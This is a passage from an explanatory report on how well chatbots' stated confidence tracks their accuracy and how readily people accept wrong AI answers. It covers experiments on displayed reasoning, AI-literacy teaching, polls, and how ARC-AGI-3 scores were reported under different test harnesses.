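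With all three models, readers gave the lowest ratings to answers that came with "not sure", higher ratings to those with "somewhat sure", and the highest to those with "sure". They also gave higher ratings to longer explanations, although these didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements.

Steyvers and colleagues then used their existing data to estimate what would happen if a chatbot's wording matched its model confidence. They wrote a rule that assigned "not sure" to answers with low model confidence, "somewhat sure" to those in the middle and "sure" to the rest, then kept only the ratings from people who had happened to see the wording the rule would have chosen. Calibration and discrimination were both better in those ratings than with the original explanations. The researchers tuned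 the rule's cut-offs on the same data, which may slightly exaggerate the improvement, but they report that the result doesn't depend much on the exact settings.

Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to improve on the model. They chose its answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A participant who doubted the model's answer still had to work out which of the other three options was correct. Outside an experiment, users who doubt an answer can look it up, so better judgement could help more there if people act on it.

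### How hard the questions were

The researchers chose questions that spread the models' confidence roughly evenly from low to high, so PaLM 2 was right on only 50% of its questions, GPT-3.5 on 55% and GPT-4o on 63%. People who tend to give high ratings were bound to look overconfident on such a set.

If the reader in the worked example gave the same ratings to a model that was right 90% of the time in both groups, her calibration error would be 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, all of it from underconfidence. The study is good evidence that people don't lower their ratings enough when a model is often wrong, but it can't show how much they overestimate a chatbot in ordinary use, where most questions are easier.

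The discrimination result is more robust because it compares right answers with wrong ones and doesn't depend directly on how many there are of each. But the gap between models and people may be smaller in everyday use. Models' probabilities are mostly high on everyday questions, so spreading their confidence evenly probably made the probabilities look more informative than they are on such questions.

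### Why the wording gives so little away

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why a model with informative probabilities writes uninformative explanations. People like long, confident explanations, so training on human preferences may produce more of them. Or, once a model has given an answer, the most likely text to follow may be text that supports it. The experiment encouraged this, because the researchers fixed the answer before asking for an explanation.

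Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six models a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The models rated the same answer higher when it appeared in the chatbot's part of the conversation than when it appeared in the user's. The average gap was 16 percentage points when the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to "true", 18 when they asked for a percentage, and 27 when the model chose a phrase between "very low" and "very high", the form closest to what users see. The gap ranged from 2.5 points for the larger Llama model to 46 for the larger Qwen model. All six were models that anyone can download, and the leading commercial chatbots may behave differently.

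In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) asked three models from 2024 how many of ten questions they could answer, without having them answer any. These estimates were less overconfident than those the models gave along with their answers, especially on hard questions, which suggests that producing an answer inflates a model's stated confidence. In another test, telling a model to act as an expert raised its stated confidence and telling it to act as a layman lowered it, while its accuracy stayed about the same.

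Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University compared people with successive versions of ChatGPT, Google's Bard (later Gemini) and Anthropic's Sonnet and Haiku over two years. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* summarises their 2025 paper in *Memory & Cognition* for the university. People and chatbots estimated their scores before and after answering trivia questions, forecasting American football games and the Academy Awards, and identifying hand-drawn sketches. Both tended to be overconfident beforehand, but only people lowered their estimates afterwards. Someone who expected 18 right answers and got 15 would typically then guess about 16. The chatbots tended, if anything, to become more confident. Gemini predicted that it would recognise 10 of 20 sketches, recognised fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had recognised more than 14.

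Gemini's result on the sketches is an extreme case. ChatGPT-4 recognised 12.5 of the 20 sketches, about as many as people did. *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie, 2024), an early version of the football study, found ChatGPT well calibrated and people slightly underconfident, although neither was good at telling which of its predictions would come true. Oppenheimer argues that users don't notice a chatbot's overconfidence because people learn from birth to read signs of doubt in each other, such as a furrowed brow or a slow reply, and a chatbot gives far fewer of them.

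### Do newer models know themselves better?

All these models are old, and some newer ones are much better calibrated, but only on some tasks. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that the average confidence stated by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on that task was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. But in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which tested models as question-answering agents, OpenAI's model stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's model was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find.

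The largest gap between confidence and accuracy comes from open problems in mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra selected 100 unproved conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it settled 10% of the conjectures. Part of the gap comes from the selection, because choosing problems the model expects to solve favors those on which its estimate was too high.

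In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), which tested models that judge whether a text contains hallucinations, the set of questions accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the choice of model for 15%. The two GPT-6 models were the most overconfident, with average confidence 16 and 18 points above their accuracy, while four other models were only mildly overconfident. In *AgentTime* (2026), Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its own programming work by more than ten points, while GPT-5.6 Sol consistently overrated its own. A user therefore can't correct for a chatbot's overconfidence by subtracting a fixed amount from the confidence it states.

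Discrimination matters more to someone deciding which answers to check. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) had 33 models answer up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions and state their confidence from 0 to 100. Discrimination scores ranged from 0.50, for a very small Google model, to 0.81, for Claude Opus 4.6. Oppenheimer's co-author Trent Cash recommends asking a chatbot how sure it is when a question is important, and treating a low figure as a good reason for doubt. Cacioli's results support this for the better models. Their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than Steyvers and colleagues' participants did by reading explanations, although the questions were different. A high figure is less useful. On questions that Claude Opus 4.1 had got confidently wrong and Opus 4.5 also got wrong, Opus 4.5's average confidence was lower than Opus 4.1's,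 but still 81%.

Some products contain better signals of whether an answer is right. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) found a discrimination score of 0.90 on 1,271 medical exam questions for a GPT-6 model that gives each option a probability. Of the answers it gave a probability of at least 90%, 2.7% were wrong.

Most questions put to chatbots don't come with a list of options. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that discrimination scores on factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. In its simulation, a model with a score of 0.71 that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold 52% of its right answers to bring its error rate down to 5%. Few people would want to use such a chatbot, so developers have a strong reason to let it answer even when it is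 unsure.

### Fluency and "epistemia"

The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi and his colleagues call it "epistemia" when people take fluent writing as a sign of truth. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Quattrociocchi describes it as a flaw in how people interpret language models, caused by readers being primed to trust fluency. The group's paper, *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes a wider condition that produces "the experience of knowing without the labor of judgment". They attribute the problem partly to schools and tests that reward answers for sounding right, not just to naive users.

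In one of the group's experiments, 50 people and six language models rated how credible various news sources were and gave their reasons. The models often reached similar conclusions to people, but people referred to outside facts and past experience, while the models' reasons reflected patterns in language. The experiment didn't test whether someone reading a chatbot's answer mistakes fluency for truth.

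Steyvers and colleagues' finding on length is closer to such a test, and it fits the idea, since extra words raised people's confidence without improving their judgement. But the same readers gave lower ratings when the text included "I am not sure", so fluency didn't make them ignore other cues. Chatbots would probably mislead them less if they hedged when they had reason to.

Quattrociocchi also argues that a model cannot know when it is hallucinating, because it cannot represent truth. The evidence on discrimination counts against the strong form of this claim, since a model's probabilities, whatever they represent, separate its right answers from its wrong ones better than its readers can. A user who believed Quattrociocchi would see no point in asking a chatbot how sure it is, although the reply can be useful. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) accepts the warning that text can look like knowledge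 without the usual grounds for it, but objects to basing that warning on a comparison between human and machine judgement.

### Does showing the steps help?

Many chatbots now show the reasoning a model writes before its reply, which researchers call a chain of thought, or a summary of it. Like Claude's account of how it had added two numbers, this text may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

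*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that people take a chatbot's displayed reasoning as evidence that it understands. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" resemble a person thinking aloud, so the chatbot seems capable of judgement. That alone doesn't make people defer to it, since they wouldn't ask just anyone to calculate a drug dose. They defer when the chatbot also seems to know better than they do, and the reputation of machines for precision and objectivity encourages that belief. They may then assume that a chatbot that reasons well about one subject will reason well about others.

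Lack and colleagues would therefore discourage asking models to give users reasons for their answers. Doctors prescribe some drugs even though nobody fully understands how they work, because trials have shown that they help patients, and the paper recommends the same kind of evidence for medical AI.

This is an argument, not an experiment, and the paper concedes that the evidence from everyday use is largely anecdotal. The argument is consistent with the finding that people who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took its advice more often, while those who rated it as more conscious did not.

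In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people played hiring managers who made a decision about each candidate, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their minds. In the second half, participants also saw a score for the candidate's personality, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't have it. In this half, people who saw only the message "AI is thinking" agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time. Those who also saw a short account of its reasoning agreed 81.3% of the time, and those who saw a long account agreed 81.7% of the time. The personality score improved decisions in all three groups, by 18 percentage points without the reasoning but only 15 or 16 with it.

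The effect is small but clear. Every group knew that the AI was "thinking", so the difference must come from the displayed steps, not that word. The long account was no more persuasive than the short one, whereas longer explanations were more persuasive in Steyvers and colleagues' study.

People can also overlook flaws in a model's reasoning. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, inserted omissions, contradictions and invented details into a model's reasoning about moral situations and showed it to 800 people. Participants often trusted the reasoning if they agreed with its conclusion, even when it was flawed. A confident tone made them scrutinise the reasoning less, but hardly changed how much they agreed with it or said they trusted it.

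Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether the steps help people spot wrong answers. They gave 125 high-school graduates eight problems each from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which were too hard for most of them to solve. Each problem came with an answer from DeepSeek-R1, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for judging the answers correctly. They were split into five groups that differed in what they saw besides the answer.

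| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't quite support their conclusion that reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right. People who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones, which is what a useful explanation should achieve. The results for the one-sided argument fit the conclusion better, but it raised acceptance of wrong answers by only four points, and a difference that small is uncertain with 25 people in each group. Showing people arguments both for and against the answer reduced mistaken acceptance the most.

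Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether what they had read helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The one-sided argument did best, with 83% of responses calling it helpful, compared with 57% for the full reasoning. But a different model had written that argument afterwards, so it played no part in producing the answer. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to Lack and colleagues' central claim, because participants felt that they understood how the AI reached its answer from a text unconnected with that process.

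Visible steps can still help people who are able to check them. Lim, Shin and Hong (*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, 2026) took correct solutions by OpenAI's GPT-5, planted a single mistake in some of them, and showed them to 50 people in six formats. When the solution was a plain sequence of steps, people located the mistake 95.5% of the time and wrongly flagged 7.7% of the correct solutions. With the most popular format, which puts a plan before the working, those figures were 57.1% and 19.2%. When the solution gave an answer with hardly any working, people located the mistake 60% of the time.

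These tasks were easier to follow than entrance-exam problems. The participants also saw every step, whereas users of the leading commercial chatbots normally see a summary, which can leave out the step that went wrong. In Palod and colleagues' study, people who read a summary correctly judged 56% of the answers, compared with 54% for those who saw no reasoning.

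## Do mistaken beliefs about chatbots make people rely on them too much?

Many writers on AI assume that a wrong theory of how chatbots work leads people to trust them too much and therefore accept answers they should have checked, harming themselves or others. *How do people think AI works?* relies on this assumption when it argues that people who picture a database will take a chatbot's answers for verified facts. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* concludes from it that lessons in AI literacy could correct people's misconceptions. If the assumption is right, people who learn a better theory should accept fewer wrong answers.

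### Counting both kinds of mistake

To test this, researchers have to measure overreliance and underreliance, and the clearest way is as two rates:

$$\text{overreliance} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all wrong answers}} \qquad \text{underreliance} = \frac{\text{right answers rejected}}{\text{all right answers}}$$

Suppose a chatbot gives a user 100 answers and 90 are right. She accepts 88 of the right answers and 9 of the 10 wrong ones, so her underreliance is about 2% (2/90) and her overreliance is 90% (9/10).

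She has done well, even though the second figure sounds alarming. If she had accepted every answer, she would have 90 right. She has 88, plus any of the three rejected questions that she gets right some other way. If she could have answered only 60 of the questions correctly on her own, accepting nearly everything is a sensible policy on average, but it is a very poor way to catch errors, since she caught only one in ten.

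Whether she should check more depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. Let *a* be the chatbot's accuracy, *d* the chance that a check catches an error, *L* the cost of an error that slips through and *c* the cost of a check. Checking pays when

$$(1-a)\,d\,L > c$$

Suppose a check takes two minutes and catches half of all errors, and each missed error takes an hour to fix. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, a check saves 0.1 × 0.5 × 60 = 3 minutes on average, more than the two it takes, so the user should check. If it is right 99% of the time, a check saves only 0.3 minutes, so she should stop checking. Her overreliance, measured as the share of wrong answers she accepts, then rises from 50% to 100%, but the time she loses per answer to checks and mistakes falls from 5 minutes to 0.6. She should still check answers where a mistake would be worse than losing 400 minutes, such as a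 drug dose.

People also get worse at finding errors as errors become rarer. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes a study in which people searching images for targets missed more than half of them when only 10% of the images contained one. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies this effect to AI and argues that very accurate output can take more effort to verify than less accurate output. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which supervisors need higher pay to stay vigilant as an AI improves. Overreliance will therefore probably rise as models get better, even if people's beliefs about chatbots become no less accurate.

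Some studies measure overreliance differently and reach more optimistic conclusions. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) reports that students ignored a correct suggestion from ChatGPT and answered wrongly in 14.6% of 315 attempts, and followed an incorrect one in 4.1%. It concludes that they did not over-rely. But these are shares of all attempts, and when a chatbot is usually right, people have few chances to accept a wrong answer. Measured this way, overreliance for the user in the example is only 9%.

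*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of quiz teams working with AI, counts a team as over-relying only if it had the right answer and gave it up. Teams did so 1.7% of the time and missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from the AI's help. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team passed up the right answer much more often, 64.5% of the time.

### Better than alone, no better than the chatbot

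In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) describe a case in which people relied heavily on a chatbot and mostly gained from it. They gave 246 Americans 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test and a chat window running GPT-4o, which participants had to consult at least once per problem. Participants averaged 13.0 right answers, compared with 9.5 for 3,543 people who had done the same problems without AI in an earlier study. GPT-4o alone averaged 13.65 over 100 runs, so participants would have done slightly better by accepting its answer every time. In fact, 59% described doing roughly that, pasting in the question and taking the reply.

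Participants thought they had solved 16.5 problems and that the AI alone would have solved 17.7, so they overestimated the AI by about as much as they overestimated themselves. This fits the usual explanation that mistaken beliefs about chatbots make people rely on them too much, since a person who copies answers from a system she believes to be nearly perfect will expect a high score.

The second experiment weakens that reading. Fernandes and colleagues offered 452 new participants money for estimating their own scores accurately, and this time had one group work without AI. The AI group averaged 13.3 and guessed 17.1, while the unaided group averaged 9.7 and guessed 13.6. Both overestimated by almost four points, so on this measure AI didn't make people worse at judging themselves. Dolan (2025) nevertheless wrote in a press article, *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess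 their own competence*, that AI can improve performance while distorting people's ability to assess it.

In the first experiment, people who rated their technical knowledge of AI more highly overestimated their scores slightly more (a correlation of 0.21). Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, said in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy may be too technical to help people use these systems well. But the scale measures what people say they know, and those who overrate their knowledge may simply overrate their scores too. When Rismanchian and colleagues tested students' knowledge with questions, those who knew more overestimated chatbots less.

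### Teaching people a better theory

These correlations don't show what would happen if somebody's theory changed. Puppart and Aru (2025) came closest to testing this in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. They randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts. One only introduced ChatGPT, while the other also explained that it is a statistical model trained to predict the next token, listed its limitations and gave tips on using it. Students then worked through eight maths puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT. Half of the recommendations were wrong, and the researchers had chosen wrong ones that looked trustworthy at first sight.

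| Text | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction only | 81% | 56% |
| Introduction, how ChatGPT works, limitations and tips | 63% | 49% |

The longer text didn't clearly reduce overreliance, and it raised underreliance from 19% to 37%. Readers of the short text accepted right recommendations 25 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The gap was 14 points for readers of the longer text, so if anything they were worse at telling the two apart. They seem to have learned that ChatGPT makes mistakes without learning how to spot them.

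With 19 students in one group and 17 in the other, the experiment could easily have missed a real 20-point drop in overreliance. Puppart and Aru also cite two earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce overreliance, though they note that people may trust ChatGPT differently from the simulated AI systems used in earlier experiments.

Longer teaching with practice looks more promising. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop in a French middle school. Pupils learned how language models produce text and why they fail, then practised judging prompts and replies on topics unrelated to the later test. Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who hadn't attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

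Unlike the Estonian students, the workshop pupils became more careful mainly with the faulty prompts. They accepted these 52% of the time, compared with 67% for the other pupils, but used the good prompts about as often (74% and 79%). When they accepted a faulty prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They were also better at judging whether the replies were correct, and scored 11.4 out of 20 on the problems, compared with 10.3.

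Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes to groups by timetable instead of assigning pupils at random, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test, so the groups may have differed from the start. The workshop also taught theory and practice together, and the practice alone could explain the results. Pupils' behaviour improved, but their answers to a questionnaire about AI, which included questions on trust, hardly changed. The usual causal explanation would not predict this.

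People can learn a better theory of how chatbots work. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026), 162 students explained why language models make mistakes, before and after training small models themselves. Mentions of misconceptions, such as the idea that the model searches the web, fell from 37 to 10. These results don't show which answers the students would accept. Where researchers have measured both beliefs and reliance, as Chen and colleagues did with their machine, tool and companion videos, overall reliance stayed the same.

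Beliefs about a system's motives may matter more than beliefs about how it works. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people relied less on an AI's help with writing when the researchers described it as having values. Writing usually has no single right answer, though, so this doesn't show that relying on the AI less was better.

### Other reasons to accept a wrong answer

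If people's theories of chatbots explain so little, something else must lead them to accept wrong answers. They may accept an answer simply because it is available. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that few people would have written about online, and used Step 3.5 Flash, a model that got them wrong almost every time.

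Participants in the first two experiments declined to answer 36% and 44% of the time without AI, and 6% and 3% of the time when they could ask it. In a later experiment, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 with AI, while the share of right answers fell from 28% to 10%. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, as summaries do in many search engines, people declined 1% of the time, compared with 35% without it.

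Financial stakes helped a little. Participants who gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one asked for advice slightly less often (4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4) and were right 17% of the time instead of 10%. When the researchers repeated the stakes before every question, people with AI declined 8% of questions, up from 2%.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain the result, because the advice was usually wrong, but participants had no easy way to know that. When a right answer wins ten cents and a wrong one loses ten cents, answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right is above 50%. People with AI who faced those stakes put their confidence at about 74 out of 100, so given what they believed, most were right to answer. They were mistaken in believing that an AI would know the colour of a uniform in a film, which is easy for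 anyone who remembers the scene. The experiments varied access to AI and the money at stake, but not participants' beliefs about how AI works, so they leave open whether someone who understood that the model had learned mostly from text would have been more doubtful.

Stronger models would have done better. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed the hardest question but were often right on the others.

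Wrong answers from an AI seem to mislead people even when they aren't in a hurry. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which invites quick wrong answers. Participants could consult an AI that had hidden instructions to answer some problems correctly and others incorrectly. Compared with people who had no AI, their accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, people accepted the wrong answers 80% of the time. The wrong answers lowered accuracy with or without time pressure, and paying participants and telling them how they had done didn't remove the effect.

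The effort of checking is harder to rule out as an explanation. In the Estonian experiment, students who spent longer deciding accepted fewer wrong recommendations but also rejected more right ones. In a small study, *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people evaluated chatbot replies in three rounds and relied more on surface features, such as fluency, as the tasks became denser. Neither study shows whether people would have been more accurate if checking had been easier.

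The wording of an answer also changes how much people rely on it, while their beliefs about the chatbot presumably stay the same. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 very hard geography questions in English and 30 in their other language. Each question came with the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and the person chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up.

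When a reply opened with strongly confident words, people relied on it 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They also relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers routinely hedge more, so a hedge in Japanese is a weaker sign of doubt. GPT-4o also hedged more in Japanese, in 59% of its replies, but the extra hedges didn't make readers more cautious.

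Rathi and colleagues also measured how often models are wrong when they sound certain. GPT-4o's strongly worded answers to exam questions were wrong 11% of the time in English and 15% in Japanese. They multiplied each error rate by the matching reliance rate to get an "overreliance risk" of 7% in English and 12% in Japanese. For Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the risk was 25% in English and 55% in Japanese.

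If people rely on wrong replies as often as on right ones, the product is the expected share of confident replies that are both wrong and relied on. The experiment couldn't test that assumption, because each reply stopped before giving the answer. It is also debatable whether these people relied on GPT-4o too much. A source that is right 85% to 89% of the time when it sounds sure is reasonable to consult on obscure capital cities, although GPT-4o may have been less accurate on those than on exam questions.

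In an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. The result for sources is more encouraging than the interviews in which citations reassured people who never opened them, perhaps because people in an experiment have more reason to check.

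*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a similar benefit in fact-checking, without people having to learn how the AI worked. When the AI was right, people who saw only the evidence it had collected, not its verdict, were right 79% of the time, compared with 71% for people without help. When the AI was wrong, they did no worse than people without help (64% and 62%). Showing the verdict helped more when it was right but did more harm when it was wrong.

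### Distrust in polls, use in practice

Polls suggest a large gap between people's attitudes to AI and their use of it. Guskin and Schreier (2026), in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, collected three US polls from June 2026. Pew found that 49% of adults had used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, yet 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% a positive one. In a CNN poll, 69% trusted AI companies "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for their users. KFF, a health research organisation, found that 29% used AI at least monthly for health information, up from 17% in 2024.

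Some of the gap arises because these are different questions. Someone can expect AI to destroy jobs, distrust the companies that make it and still correctly believe that a chatbot will give her a good recipe. Some of it may also arise because different people gave the different answers. If the Pew and CNN samples are comparable, 49% of adults use chatbots and 69% have little or no trust in the companies, so at least 18% must be in both groups. But the 24% who use chatbots daily could all, in principle, come from the 31% who didn't express distrust.

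Users express much more confidence in polls that ask about the answers themselves. In KFF's poll, 56% of those who use AI for health information were confident that they could tell true information from false, which Steyvers and colleagues' readers could barely do. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,499 UK adults just after the 2024 general election for *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025). They found that 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had used a chatbot to research politics. Of these, 87% found the chatbots accurate, although in earlier surveys people had trusted AI about as much as politicians.

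In the Searchlight poll, users and non-users of chatbots were about equally likely to know what hallucinating means and to believe that chatbots look answers up. If mistaken beliefs drew people to chatbots, or accurate ones kept them away, the groups should differ more. But the poll measured use, and two people who use a chatbot equally often can differ greatly in how many of its mistakes they accept.

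There is better evidence that trust leads to reliance than that people's theories about chatbots lead to trust. Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more followed it more, but this is a correlation. Experiments that changed people's experience of a system are more convincing. People bid less to use the diagram tool after seeing it make more errors, and parents who had seen strange errors were less likely to choose the chatbot Dewey. Telling people to be less trusting works less well. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, from the German research centre TRR 318, describes two experiments in which people classified images with an AI whose advice got steadily worse. Urging participants to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

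### From reliance to harm

The harm from overreliance depends on how often the AI is wrong. Shaw and Nave measured a 25-point gain when the AI was right and a 15-point loss when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same whatever the mix of right and wrong answers, people would gain on average from any AI that was right more than 37.5% of the time, since 25 × 0.375 equals 15 × 0.625. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants lost heavily because their AI was almost never right. Fernandes and colleagues' participants gained about three and a half points out of 20 because their AI was right two-thirds of the time.

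Researchers sometimes mistake a missing benefit for harm. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17 points on questions the AI got right and by 5 points on questions it got wrong, though the 5-point gain could be due to chance. The paper treats this gap as a sign of overreliance. But even when the AI was wrong, people did no worse with its help than without it, so any reliance on it didn't lower their accuracy.

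Luettgau and colleagues tested whether chatbots mislead people about contested issues, as many expect them to. They had 1,147 people in the UK rate how far they agreed with true and false statements on climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person then researched two of the four topics, using either an internet search engine or a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from the French company Mistral, and rated the statements again. Research increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones, and the effect was almost the same in both groups. The estimated difference between the groups was 0.02 points on a seven-point scale, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbot users finished in 17.9 minutes on average, compared with 19.8 for search engine users.

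In a second set of trials, with 1,711 people, the researchers instructed GPT-4o either to support whatever the user already believed or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither version left people with less accurate beliefs than ordinary GPT-4o did.

These trials are strong evidence against the idea that asking a chatbot about politics generally misinforms people. They don't show that participants were good at catching errors, because they didn't measure how many wrong answers people saw or accepted. A group that accepted 90% of the wrong answers it saw would still end up well informed if its chatbot was usually right. The sessions were also short. Participants had rated the statements beforehand, so they had a good idea of which claims to look into, unlike people who pick up a false claim from a chatbot while asking about something else.

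## How are AI capabilities reported, and how do people read the reports?

People can't try every new model, so part of what they believe about AI comes from test scores that companies publish and journalists repeat. In November 2026, news sites reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar games. The score is correct, but the same model scored 70.3% on the setup that the ARC Prize Foundation, which owns the test, uses to compare companies. Readers need some idea of how the test works to interpret either score.

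### What 100% means

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The foundation tests companies' models on 55 unpublished games.

The score for each level compares the number of moves the model made, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*:

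$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A model that takes 100 moves where the baseline is 10 earns 1% for that level. Thinking doesn't count as a move, however long it takes. Later levels count for more, each level's score has a cap slightly above 100%, and a model that fails a level can't get 100% for the game.

The baseline comes from ten members of the public who tried each game. For every level, the foundation ranked the people who finished it by their number of moves and used the count of a middle finisher, such as the third of five. It kept a game only if at least two of the ten people had completed it. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one. A typical person would probably score lower.

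A score of 70.3% doesn't mean that the model solved 70.3% of the puzzles, because the score also depends on how many moves it used. A model that finished every level but used about 19% more moves than the baseline would score about 70%. So would a model that matched the baseline in 70% of the games and made no progress in the rest, though it would be much less dependable.

### Two setups, two winners

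A harness is the software that shows a model each screen and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company and carries forward only the notes the model selects. A provider adapter, built around one company's features, also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from both setups for the model OpenAI released in September 2026, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) does the same for two later models.

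| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google, October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI, November) | 70.3% | 100% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score on the standard harness, 81.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, but only with its adapter, so a reader who sees just that score won't learn that Claude did better when both models used the same harness.

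The adapter affected GPT-6 Astra's score more than its reasoning effort did. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the model scored 96.7% through the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", and 62.7% on the standard harness at maximum effort.

GPT-6.2 Astra's scores of 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the adapter are both legitimate. The standard harness is the better guide to which model is stronger under equal conditions. The adapter uses features that any developer can switch on, so its score is closer to what a customer can get from a finished product. This is Lin's distinction between a model and the product built on it, and a headline with one number can describe only one of them.

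### From the launch to the headline

GPT-6 Astra's launch in September is a better-documented example of test conditions being left out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", without naming the harness in that sentence. News stories then compared this score with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got on the standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on the same harness, which is still a very large improvement. The Next Web admitted that its launch story had made the unfair comparison.

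The 99.9% was also the best of several runs. Through the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 98.6% at maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% at a lower setting. OpenAI reported 98.6% in a draft it sent to journalists before the launch and 99.99% in the live post. Fortune found that OpenAI changed five other figures after publication, including the model's hallucination rate, which went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points from run to run.

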